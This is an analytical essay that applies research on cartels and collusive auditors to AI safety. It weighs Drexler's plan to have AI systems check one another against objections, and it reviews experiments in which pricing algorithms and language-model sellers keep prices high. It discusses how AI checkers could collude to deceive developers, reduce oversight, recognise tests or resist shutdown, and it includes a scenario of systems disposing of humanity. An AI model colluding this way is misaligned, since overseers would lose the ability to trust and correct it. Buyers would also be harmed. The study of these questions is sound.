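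An auditor can simply avoid looking too closely, without taking a bribe or telling a lie. Ehrmann and Prinz interpret the scandal at Wirecard, a German payments company, this way. Wirecard's auditor, EY, said the company's managers had deceived it. But a special investigator from a rival firm, KPMG, testified that his team had relied essentially on standard auditing methods, such as asking third parties to confirm information.

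Partners may also suffer little when their firm collapses. Arthur Andersen broke up after it was convicted in 2002 of obstructing justice in connection with its client Enron. Most of its partners and employees quickly found work at other large auditing firms, and one smaller competitor hired 60 partners and 500 other staff. Firms can recover too. EY gained important audit clients in 2021, despite the scandal at its client Wirecard.

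This evidence is suggestive at best. Most of Andersen's staff had nothing to do with Enron, so their new jobs do not show that employers overlook misconduct. Ehrmann and Prinz also count 84 large accounting scandals, of which auditors reported only about 11 per cent and regulators about half. But a fraud that an auditor stops early may never become a scandal, so the list understates how often auditors stop fraud.

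### Betrayal without a reward

Kofman and Lawarrée's paired auditors stay honest because each can gain by exposing the other. The auditors in Gujarat couldn't gain this way under the old rules. An auditor who reported the truth risked losing the client and earned nothing extra, so the arrangement between plant and auditor could last without trust or any threat of retaliation. It didn't need a hidden payment either, since the plant could openly reward a favourable report by paying the fee and hiring the same auditor again.

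Cheating did little to undermine collusion in either record, but for different reasons. Cartel members had much to gain by undercutting one another, and many did, but their partners usually found out and often resolved it without a price war. The auditors had nothing to gain by defecting until the researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work.

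## The argument that these results carry over to AI systems, and the objections

Drexler's proposal would put AI developers in much the same position as the tax authority. The developers want answers from a highly capable AI system, including answers about AI safety, but the system might deceive them to pursue its own goals. They could have other systems check its answers, but a familiar objection is that checkers that are just as capable and untrustworthy would collude with it. Drexler replied in 2019 that developers can prevent this by how they build and combine the systems, even if they can't trust any one of them.

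### Six conditions

In 2019 Drexler listed five conditions that help colluders and five opposite ones that hinder them. He added communication as a sixth in 2022, and his 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, keeps all six. He argues that engineers often have ordinary reasons to choose the conditions that hinder collusion.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | Ordinary reason to choose the second |
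|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals lead to better answers |
| Collusion works even if some defect | Collusion fails unless all take part | Several different critics catch more bad answers |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Proposers and critics have opposed tasks anyway |
| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Components depend less on one another |
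| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions, mostly hidden | A fixed model without memory gives stable results |
| Common knowledge of all this | Little shared knowledge of the situation | Each system needs only the information for its task |

Drexler based the list on elementary game theory, not on studies of cartels. The economic evidence supports some items on the list much better than others.

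The argument that these results carry over to AI systems is strongest on communication and repetition. In Harrington's experiment, free conversation raised prices much more than price announcements did, so restricting what AI systems can say to each other probably hinders collusion. A model that keeps no record of earlier problems can't retaliate for what happened in them, and hiding each system's decisions from the others makes defection harder to detect.

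Having many systems is a less reliable safeguard. Hanaki and Masiliūnas's experiment suggests that adding members hinders collusion largely by shrinking each member's share. If the systems collude to get something they can all have at once, such as less human oversight, an extra member doesn't reduce anyone's share.

A larger group can even help conspirators. When Drexler posted his argument online in 2022, one commenter pointed out that new dictators often purge their inner circle because a plotter can more easily gather enough support for a coup in a large one. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans. Both can be right, depending on how many people a plot needs. Suppose each member of the circle would join with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and any five are enough. A plot then succeeds 1 per cent of the time in a circle of six and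 76 per cent of the time in a circle of 20. If the plot needs everyone, it succeeds less than once in a thousand times with six members and practically never with 20. Adding critics therefore helps only if any one of them can expose a lie, which is Drexler's second condition.

The economic results on whether diversity makes collusion harder are mixed. Unequal costs and capacities do make it harder, but unequal patience is a serious obstacle only for sellers who can't negotiate unequal shares. Cartel theory has no counterpart to opposed goals, because every firm in its models wants only its own profit. The closest case is Kofman and Lawarrée's model of paired auditors, but there the principal uses rewards to create the conflict, and the auditors don't have to wish each other ill.

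The electronic mail game supports the sixth condition, but only for players who pursue their own interests. Two AI systems trained into the same fixed habit might coordinate by following it, without either working out what the other knows.

Drexler's original argument was about oracles, systems that only answer questions. By 2025 he was applying it to larger arrangements in which some systems propose plans, others advise the humans who choose among them, and specialised agents carry the plans out while further systems supervise. Carrying out a plan usually involves many steps that leave a record, so the agents will often meet again and see what the others did. This makes the fifth condition much harder to satisfy for this kind of work than for separate questions.

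Developers also may not choose the safer conditions. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post that takes a position between Drexler and his critics, accepts that his measures are affordable but doubts that a typical software developer would pay for them unless worried about collusion. It compares them to computer security, which people tend to neglect even when it is worth the cost.

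### Cooperation without similar goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity, was the best-known critic in the 2022 discussion. He thought it hubris to expect a human designer to stop 20 systems far more intelligent than people from cooperating if all of them would do better when all cooperated than when all defected. He argued that the systems might find a strategy the designer had not considered.

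In his view, the systems don't need similar goals to collude. Only a pair with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from working together, and he doubted that anyone could produce such a pair with current training methods. Another participant gave the example of two systems that want to use the universe in incompatible ways. Both may still prefer getting rid of humanity and tossing a coin for control to giving humans time to switch them both off. If each values its own control at 1 and everything else at 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each and being switched off is worth 0.

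This shows that systems with different goals can both gain from a deal. The same is true of the players in every prisoner's dilemma, yet in a single round the soft-drink makers still undercut each other. In the coin-toss example, the system that loses the toss is left with nothing, so it has no reason to respect the result. It might warn the humans in return for even a small share of control. The gain from the deal does not make the loser keep its word, so the systems need something else that does.

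They also have to agree on a division. One idea is for the systems to replace their separate goals with a joint one. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two players with different beliefs and goals who build a single machine to act for both. Even if the players have common knowledge of their situation, an efficient machine has to shift priority over time towards the player whose beliefs better predict what it observes, rather than give each player's interests a fixed weight. Two systems that each expect to predict better would both welcome this arrangement, but one of them will lose priority and might then prefer to leave.

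Some researchers have the opposite worry, that powerful AI systems will fail to cooperate and end up in damaging conflicts. The EA Foundation has published a research agenda on how to prevent this. There would be little need for such research if AI systems automatically cooperated whenever they stood to gain from it.

On enforcement, Yudkowsky argued that capable systems could predict one another. Each would consider the range of systems it might be facing and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Another participant suggested that systems partly aligned with human interests might instead side with humans against the rest. The counter-argument was that such coalitions would exclude humans because they can't predict the other members well enough to be useful partners.

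### What each side has to prove

Much of the exchange was about the burden of proof. In the replies collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler stresses that he was arguing against the universal claim that highly capable systems will always collude. To refute it, he needs only some arrangement in which they don't. He thought that rejecting a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem", and that nobody had produced one.

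Yudkowsky did not expect a proof either. He granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligent systems would include a defector, but thought that what matters is which systems people can build. He could also imagine fairly weak systems failing to cooperate, but asked how anyone could use them to protect the world from stronger ones arriving six months later. Drexler replied that systems with limited tasks can still be excellent at engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks. He argued that defenders could use them to prepare, so that stronger systems would later have little power to do harm, whatever they planned.

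Yudkowsky also objected to the design itself, because systems that look for deception in one another have to reason about minds, deception and conflict, and they would need the same skills to collude. He thought it safer, though still very dangerous, to build one system that thinks about a single technical problem, and to shut the project down if the system ever starts thinking about minds.

Adam Jermyn liked Drexler's framing but questioned whether showing that some safe arrangement exists is a useful standard, since people choosing between approaches need to know how likely each is to work. He doubted, for instance, that developers could do much to restrict communication between models that operate over the internet, where much of their commercial value lies. Drexler agreed that such considerations have to be weighed. Even if a developer knows that some arrangement prevents collusion, she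 still has to find out whether her own does.

Some people have sided with Drexler on large groups and with Yudkowsky on pairs. One commenter on a later safety proposal was convinced that collusion can be made very unlikely in a large, carefully designed group of AI systems. But he expected collusion to become almost certain in an unconstrained game between two systems as they approached superintelligence. He gave the example of debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge reach a better decision.

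The laboratory evidence on silent collusion among people supports the same conclusion. Debate is a slightly odd example, however, because one debater's win is the other's loss. Two debaters who care only about winning have no reason to collude, so the danger comes from goals that extend beyond the debate. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* gives Drexler's approach as a whole an even chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution using superintelligent advice.

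### Programs that can read each other

In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano examines how systems might get round a designer's precautions. He imagines two systems that can each try to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1. If the other system interferes, it earns 1 and the thief loses 2. In a single round, a system always gains by stopping a thief, so neither should try to steal.

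If the game repeats, both systems can steal every day, each letting the other succeed as long as the other does the same. A system that steals and also interferes earns 2 instead of 1 that day and nothing afterwards, so the critical discount factor is 0.5. The designer could try to prevent this by making them meet only once, but they can still steal both cookies if each can commit to interfering only when the other does. Ruling out commitments may not be enough if they can see each other's reasoning, and even two systems that can't communicate might coordinate if one can simulate the other. Christiano wasn't sure that he had found every loophole.

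The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz had given one of these routes a formal treatment in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his model, the players of a single-round game each submit a computer program that chooses for them, and each program can read the other's text before it decides. Suppose both soft-drink makers submit the following program:

1. Compare the other program's text with this one.
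2. If they are identical, charge the high price.
3. If they differ in any way, charge the low price.

Both sellers charge the high price and earn 10 million. If one submits a different program, the other charges the low price, and the seller who deviated can earn at most 9 million. Neither gains by changing his program, so collusion is an equilibrium of a single round and doesn't depend on the sellers being patient. Tennenholtz proved a general result that resembles the folk theorem. Programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as he could secure if the others were trying to minimize his payoff.

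The conditions are demanding. Each program must be able to read the whole of the other, and the text it reads must be the program that actually runs. The players must also have settled on exactly the same text in advance, because an extra space in one copy would make both charge the low price. As with the folk theorem, there are many equilibria, and always charging the low price is one of them.

Caspar Oesterheld later described programs that don't need to match. Each one cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and does the same. This doesn't lead to an endless chain of simulations, because eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running another simulation. Two such programs always cooperate, even if different people wrote them. If one soft-drink maker instead submits a program that always undercuts, it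 earns 12 million with probability ε and 9 million otherwise, or 9 + 3ε million on average. That is less than the 10 million it would earn by cooperating, as long as ε is below one-third.

These results strengthen Yudkowsky's argument from prediction, but they apply only to systems that have good access to one another. A system that sees only another's messages is more like a seller guessing at a rival's plans than a program reading another program's code. *Cooperation with and between AGI's* points out that a system may also lie about which code it is running, and that its goals may not exist in a form that another system could read and combine with its own.

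The developers control much of this access. They can keep each system from examining the others, and they can retrain or replace one without telling the rest. So a system that has read its partner's program can't be sure the same program will still be running when the two try to collude.

Drexler also considered AI systems that are almost completely isolated and infer one another's existence from their general knowledge. His critics worry that such systems would expect others to reason as they do and would collude on that basis. He replied that systems capable of this inference would also infer that some of the others are unlike them, including competitors and hostile judges, and would recognise that deception is risky. This is plausible where the systems doing the checking really do differ from those they check, but it offers no protection when a system is checked by another copy of itself.

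### Auditors who share a goal

All the schemes for setting colluders against one another assume that each member cares about its own payoff. AI systems might instead all want the same outcome, either because they are copies of one another or because similar training gave them similar goals. The following illustration, which is not a published result, uses Kofman and Lawarrée's game to show how much this matters.

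Take the two auditors with a bribe of 50, a reward of 60 and a punishment of 70, for whom telling the truth was the dominant strategy. Now let each auditor give her colleague's payoff a weight λ compared with her own. If both lie, each values the outcome at 50 + 50λ. If one exposes the other, she gets her reward of 60, but she also cares about her colleague's loss of 20, so she values it at 60 − 20λ. Lying together is stable if

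50 + 50λ ≥ 60 − 20λ, which means λ ≥ 1/7.

The next table gives the value of truth and of lying for an auditor with different weights.

| Weight on colleague's payoff | If the colleague is honest | If the colleague lies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | truth 0, lie −20 | truth 60, lie 50 | Both tell the truth |
| 0.2 | truth 0, lie −8 | truth 56, lie 60 | Both tell the truth or both lie |
| 0.5 | truth 0, lie 10 | truth 50, lie 75 | Both lie |

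With a weight of 0.2, the auditors no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Each wants to do what the other does, and an auditor will lie if she is at least two-thirds sure that her colleague will. Above a weight of one-third, she lies even if she expects her colleague to be honest, because she cares enough about her colleague's reward to accept the punishment.

The principal could try to restore honesty with a larger reward. For a bribe of 50 and a punishment P, the reward that makes an auditor expose a lying colleague has to exceed

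50 + λP.

Selfish auditors need a reward of a little more than 50 to betray a colleague, however harsh the punishment is. Auditors who put a weight of 0.5 on a colleague's welfare need more than 85 if the punishment is 70 and more than 120 if it is 140. The last figure is above 100, the most the reward can be given the owner's rent. Harsher punishment therefore raises the reward needed when auditors care about their colleagues, because it makes them more reluctant to have a colleague punished.

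It still discourages an auditor from lying to an honest colleague. With the reward at 60 and the punishment at 140, an auditor never gains by lying alone, at any weight between 0 and 1. But lying together becomes stable at a weight of only 1/14. The auditors have more to lose if they fail to coordinate, and less reason to betray each other once they have coordinated.

The formula also works for auditors who enjoy each other's losses. If λ is −0.2 and the punishment is 70, any reward above 36 is enough. Auditors' goals therefore don't have to be exact opposites to be useful to a principal. A modest conflict reduces the reward needed to induce betrayal, and auditors who are merely selfish will also betray each other if the principal can offer a large enough reward.

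If both auditors care only about getting the false report accepted, the scheme fails completely. Exposing the lie would defeat their only goal, and rewards and punishments don't matter to them, so there is no prisoner's dilemma for designers to exploit.

Copies raise a further difficulty, because a copy in the same situation will probably make the same choice. Suppose each auditor is selfish but thinks her colleague will match whatever she does with probability c. Lying is then worth 50c − 20(1 − c) and telling the truth is worth 60(1 − c), so lying is better if c is above about 0.62. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational player should treat her own choice as evidence of the other player's. Jermyn thought that copies which do so are reasonably likely to collude, and that nobody yet knew how to prevent it.

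Drexler accepted that copies need special care and that for some purposes a designer should count several copies as one source of information. He suggested further safeguards, such as restricting their communication and denying them a shared clock. Denying them a shared clock fits Halpern and Moses's analysis of common knowledge. It would prevent copies from timing their actions together, but it would not stop two copies from giving the same false answer to the same question.

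His main answer was to use different systems as proposers and critics. It is hard to say how different they will be, because large language models learn from much of the same text, as Jermyn noted. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* describes how published research and shared code spread useful designs between development teams. Buying a critic from a second company may therefore add less diversity than expected.

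### What replaces patience, wages and prison

Economists can usually assume that a firm wants profit and that an auditor wants to be paid and to stay out of prison. What counts as a payoff for an AI system is less clear, and depends largely on how developers train and use it.

Patience is one example. Christiano argued that a common training method, stochastic gradient descent, tends not to produce collusion. The method repeatedly adjusts a model slightly, in a direction that would have improved its score on the cases it has just seen. Suppose one system in the cookie game tries to steal and the other lets it. The second system would have scored 1 instead of 0 by interfering, so training makes it more likely to interfere. The first system's retaliation tomorrow doesn't affect this adjustment, because the method takes each day's situation as given. A system trained this way acts as if its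 discount factor were 0, which is too low for any collusion that depends on future rewards.

The mathematical guarantee behind this argument assumes that training reliably finds the best available model, which Christiano treated as a separate problem. He also thought that very long training of very flexible models might favour parts of a model that manipulate the training to preserve themselves. The argument covers systems that developers score on each action, but a system scored on the total result of a long task can learn to give up something now for a larger gain later, as a patient cartel member does.

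A language model can also act patiently because someone has asked it to. According to *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, current systems apply their intelligence to tasks when they receive a prompt or a role. The same model might therefore act like a far-sighted seller in one conversation and ignore the future in the next. Developers can influence a model's patience in a way that no competition authority can influence a firm's, but so can a user who wants prices to stay high.

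The closest equivalent of a wage is the score a system receives in training. A human auditor exposes her colleague because she expects a reward afterwards, whereas a high training score makes a system more likely to repeat what it just did, so it can work even on a system that wants nothing. But scoring teaches honesty only if the developers know which reports are honest. If they score two auditors on how often they agree, and nobody checks the books, two auditors that file the same false report will both get the highest score and become more likely to do it again. Gujarat's bonuses relied on a separate measurement of the pollution, and AI auditors need a similar independent check.

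Developers could also promise a system a reward for exposing others' collusion, such as continued use or more resources for its goals. This would work only if the system has lasting goals and believes the promise. The system could not sue if the developers broke their word, just as a cartel member cannot sue a partner who cheats.

Punishment raises similar problems. One participant in the 2022 discussion suggested that a system caught lying would in effect face death, because people would stop using it, and that this would put the systems in a prisoner's dilemma. But the threat deters only a system whose conduct depends on what will happen to it later. Withdrawing any other kind of system removes it from use without deterring others like it. The threat may also fail to deter a system that puts a goal above its own survival, if copies with the same goal remain in use.

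Unlike employers of human auditors, however, developers can save an auditor's state and run it again under different conditions. Drexler suggested doing this to find out what else a system would have done. Developers could offer the same auditor the same bribe hundreds of times, with small variations, and it would not remember earlier offers. If it accepts 1 per cent of the time, 300 independent trials have a 95 per cent chance of catching it at least once. This holds only if the system behaves in the trials as it would with a real bribe, and a system that can recognise a test may not.

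## Controlled experiments with pricing algorithms and language models

Researchers can replace the students in a laboratory market with pricing software and see whether prices rise. Many use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Emilio Calvano and colleagues, 2020). Two or more sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. A seller that charges p has a weight of e^(4(2 − p)), buying nothing has a weight of 1, and each option's share of the buyers is its weight divided by the total. If two sellers both charge 2, each serves a third of the buyers, and the remaining third buy nothing. If one seller cuts its price to 1.80, it serves 53 per cent and earns 0.42 per potential buyer instead of 0.33. With two sellers, the competitive benchmark is 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge 1.92.

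### Algorithms that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, in which an algorithm estimates how much each price is worth, given the prices everyone charged in the last round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. After each round, it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

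Here δ is the discount factor, and α determines how quickly new results replace old ones. The algorithms had no instructions to collude and could not communicate.

In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms settled on prices above the competitive benchmark. The researchers then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices returned to roughly their earlier levels, much as a cartel punishes a defector and then resumes. A critical review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), lists collusion among four such algorithms as a surprising result. It also describes an experiment that paired Q-learning with a faster-learning method, which exploited the slower algorithm instead of colluding with it.

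Other researchers doubt that these high prices come from strategy. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Asker and colleagues traced them to how Q-learning updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged. For example, suppose each soft-drink maker uses a simple algorithm that ignores the future and has one estimate per price. The estimate for the low price is 9 million, from a time when both sellers charged it, and the estimate for the high price is 10 million. Both algorithms keep charging the high price, so the low-price estimate is never updated to reflect the 12 million that undercutting would now earn.

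In this example, no threat of retaliation keeps the price high. If an algorithm moves its estimate 15 per cent of the way towards each new result, three experiments with the low price are enough to raise that estimate to 10.2 million and end the arrangement. This fits the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), which cites work finding that Q-learning produced no collusion if the algorithms experimented enough. It also cites a study in which collusive policies broke down when the researchers moved them from the training environment to a different market.

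High prices are therefore not the same as collusion, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out. Buyers lose either way, but high prices are much less secure when they depend on sellers' ignorance rather than on deterrence, because any seller who discovers that undercutting is profitable can do it without being punished. Calvano and colleagues' forced price cut is better evidence of collusion than the price level alone.

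Another reason to doubt that such algorithms would collude in practice was that they learned slowly. Calvano's needed about a million rounds to settle, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which would take 114 years at one price change an hour. The same paper finds that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs.

### Language models as sellers

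Language models do not need this long training, because they have already learned a good deal about markets from their training text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, set prices in Calvano's market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written to itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a machine. Later versions of the paper, the most recent from August 2026, add further experiments.

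Both agents were told to maximise long-run profit. In one version of the instructions, they were also told not to do anything that undermines profitability. In the other, they were told that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. In 21 runs with each version, prices ended up above the competitive benchmark. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the profitability instruction, while the average price with the other version was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices.

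The wording of the instructions mattered even more in an auction experiment where two bidders competed for an item worth the same to both. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when they stressed that higher bids win more often.

To find out whether the agents kept prices high to avoid price wars, Fish and colleagues examined their written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then returned to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with one of these sentences, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. On average it charged 0.039 more, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. The agents' written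 plans therefore affect their prices, but only slightly.

The evidence that the agents punished each other is weaker. Under the first instruction, if one agent charged 0.10 less, the other charged about 0.01 less in the next round. Because agents also tended to stay near their own last price, a permanent cut of 0.10 would eventually lower the rival's price by 0.02. Fish and colleagues see this as consistent with a reward-and-punishment scheme, but a response of this size would not deter a patient seller. By the demand formula, a seller who permanently cut his price from 1.92 to 1.66 would still earn about 16 per cent more than by colluding. The agents may react more strongly to large cuts than they do on average. They may also have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their rival would never have started.

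In February 2026 the researchers repeated the pricing experiment with the first instruction and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, so high prices persisted after two years of progress in language models.

### Unequal patience and unequal data

The GPT-4 sellers were nearly identical, whereas Drexler's proposal depends on differences. Keppo and colleagues tested several kinds of difference in the same market. Their agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese developer. The researchers first checked that a single agent could find the monopoly price by experimenting. GPT-4 was the only one of five models to pass a similar check by Fish and colleagues two years earlier.

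The researchers set each agent's patience by writing a discount factor into its instructions, 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for an impatient one. They made the data unequal by letting one agent see its rival's past prices while the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The researchers did ten runs of each kind.

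Their model of unequal data is an extension of the critical discount factor. Let ρ be the probability that a seller's rival notices when the seller undercuts. If an undetected cut goes unpunished, the seller keeps to the collusive price if

δ ≥ (cheating profit − collusive profit) / (cheating profit − collusive profit + ρ × (collusive profit − competitive profit)).

For the soft-drink makers, this gives the familiar two-thirds if the rival always notices, 0.80 if it notices half the time and 0.89 if it notices one time in four. The better-informed seller therefore has more reason to cheat, because a rival with poor data is less likely to notice.

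| Pair of sellers | Average price | Rise over competitive benchmark | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |
| Patient and impatient agent | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Full data and own data only | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Larger and smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Patient agent and fixed Q-learning | 1.51 | 2% | did not settle |
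| Patient agent and Q-learning that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% | did not settle |

The pair with unequal data behaved much as the formula suggests. In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60. The other agent tried charging more, got no response and settled at 1.55. The first agent did not react to being undercut, though a human seller in its position might have inferred the undercutting from lost sales, as Stigler's sellers do.

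The pair with unequal patience is harder to explain, because an agent with a discount factor of 0 has no reason to collude, yet both agents earned more than under competition. In a typical run, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60. The impatient agent's most profitable reply to 1.65 was 1.55, but this would have earned it only about 1 per cent more than 1.60 did, a difference it could easily miss. The patient agent kept its price up even though its rival undercut it, and both benefited. This is closer to price leadership than to an agreement enforced by punishment.

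For the two pairings with Q-learning, the researchers first trained the algorithm against a copy of itself. It then faced a language model that tried to hold a steady price, but the algorithm's price kept jumping. Keppo and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that mixing types of algorithm disrupts collusion entirely. In the pairing where the algorithm kept learning, the lowest price in the final round was still 8 per cent above the benchmark on average, about the same as for the pair with unequal data. The result also comes from an algorithm that had previously played only against a copy of itself, and learned policies often fail outside the market in which they developed.

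### A larger model and a smaller one

Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version hardly lowered the price but more than doubled the time the price took to settle. In one typical run, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 rounds and the smaller one 83 times. The smaller model could follow the larger one's steadier price. After the smaller model had settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the larger one moved to 1.75, which won it extra customers without starting a price war.

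Unequal ability can therefore help sellers settle on one price among many. If each waits for the other to act, they may never settle, but if one keeps its price fixed, the other only has to follow. Liu's model of price leadership has a similar logic. However, the two AI models tested came from the same family, so the test provides little evidence about a powerful system paired with a much weaker one of a different design.

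### From two sellers to five

Oddly, three patient agents charged more than two. Their prices were 36 per cent above the benchmark that Keppo and colleagues used, compared with 11 per cent for four agents and 3 per cent for five. But that benchmark, 1.47, is the competitive price for two sellers. By the same demand formula, the competitive price is 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. In the next table, each price is scored from 0 per cent at the competitive price for that number of sellers to 100 per cent at the monopoly price. The last column gives the critical discount factor for holding the monopoly price if any undercutting leads to permanent competition.

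| Sellers | Average price | Reported rise | Corrected rise | Score | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 73% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 100% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 42% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 26% | 0.62 |

Three sellers charged more than two partly because the monopoly price is higher with three. A third product gives buyers another alternative to buying nothing, so sellers who act together can charge more before customers leave. The agents settled at exactly 2.00, the monopoly price for three sellers, but this is also a round number, which may have made it a focal point. Ten runs of each kind are too few to conclude that three language models generally collude better than two.

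Five sellers never settled within 1,000 rounds, and their price in the table is the average of the lowest prices in the final round. Their instructions set a discount factor of 0.95, far above the 0.62 they needed to sustain collusion. Collusion at the monopoly price was an equilibrium for all four group sizes, so something other than impatience kept the larger groups from reaching it. Keppo and colleagues point to uncertainty about what the other sellers will do. In their written reasoning, the agents expressed confidence in groups of three, caution in groups of four, and fear of being undercut in groups of five. Groups of four students who could not talk to one another also had difficulty colluding, although they too were patient enough to do so.

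### The check with GPT-5-mini

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, running each kind five times. Two patient agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive benchmark. A patient agent paired with an impatient one charged 36 per cent more, and a pair with unequal data charged 42 per cent more. The researchers conclude that differences between agents weakened collusion with this model too.

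Profits followed a different pattern. The two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.92, and lost many customers. If both sellers charged the average price, the demand formula gives the following results.

| Pair of GPT-5-mini agents | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 2.31 | 14% |
| Patient and impatient agent | 2.00 | 96% |
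| Full data and own data only | 2.09 | 83% |

By this measure, the unequal pairs colluded far more successfully than the equal one, because their differences lowered an excessive price towards the most profitable level. For the DeepSeek agents, both kinds of difference reduced prices and profits. The claim that differences weaken collusion therefore rests mainly on these results.

The researchers also told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Prices dropped almost to cost in three of the four pairings, and to just below the competitive benchmark in the pairing with unequal data. An instruction that makes sellers charge 1.04 when competition would lead to 1.47 lowers prices further than preventing collusion requires. A real firm would have little reason to adopt it, and an authority would find it hard to check.

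### What an instructed time horizon can show

An agent may not adopt the patience implied by the discount factor in its instructions, though these experiments assume it does. Two GPT-5-mini agents given a discount factor of 0 charged 1.05 on average, barely above cost. A seller who cared only about today's profit would have charged more, since raising its price to 1.33 while its rival stayed at 1.05 would have more than tripled its profit. The instruction seems to have made the agents compete for customers regardless of profit.

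A milder instruction had no visible effect on prices. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The agents charged 1.685 on average, compared with 1.689 without this instruction, but their plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents think about it more.

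Even if the instruction works as intended, the patient and impatient agents differ only in when they want profit from the same market. The experiments with patience therefore do not test opposed tasks like those of Drexler's proposers and critics. They also used an extreme difference in patience. By Harrington's result, sellers of identical products with discount factors of 0.95 and 0 could not collude even if they negotiated unequal shares, so a failure to collude fully is weak evidence about agents whose horizons differ less.

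An instruction is also easy to change. A developer can give two copies of a model different horizons, and a user can later make them equal. These results show that the same model can collude more or less as a seller depending on a sentence or a number in its instructions.

### Sellers from different developers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether models from different companies collude less. Four sellers competed in Calvano's market for 200 rounds without communicating. The models were the cheapest current ones from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times. The table gives seven of these combinations, with profits scored from 0 per cent for competition to 100 per cent for monopoly. The competitive price for four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly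 price is 2.05.

| Four sellers | Profit score | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

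The Claude and Gemini agents colluded in groups of four without communicating, which groups of four people hardly ever do. The level of collusion depended far more on which models the sellers used than on whether they all used the same one. Across all combinations, markets with different models scored 31 per cent and markets with a single model scored 40 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most collusive market combined models from two developers.

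Only the market with one model of each kind scored clearly lower than the uniform markets, and half its runs ended near the competitive benchmark. The lower score may not be due to diversity, because every such market included a GPT agent, and GPT agents unsettled almost any market they were in. Prices settled in 11 of 100 runs with GPT and in 102 of 120 without it. Lee did not test a market of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek agents, which would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of including GPT.

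The GPT agents' score was negative because they usually drifted to prices around 3, so high that many buyers bought nothing, and not because they competed fiercely. Four of the all-Gemini runs also got stuck at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini agent opened. Each seller earned less than half the competitive profit at that price. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but it was a coordination failure that hurt both buyers and sellers.

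Lee's agents also rarely punished undercutting. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini agents lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents 18 per cent. A seller who cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while three rivals kept theirs unchanged would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. High prices seem to have lasted largely because the agents stopped experimenting, so a seller willing to test lower prices might have found that it could keep the extra profit.

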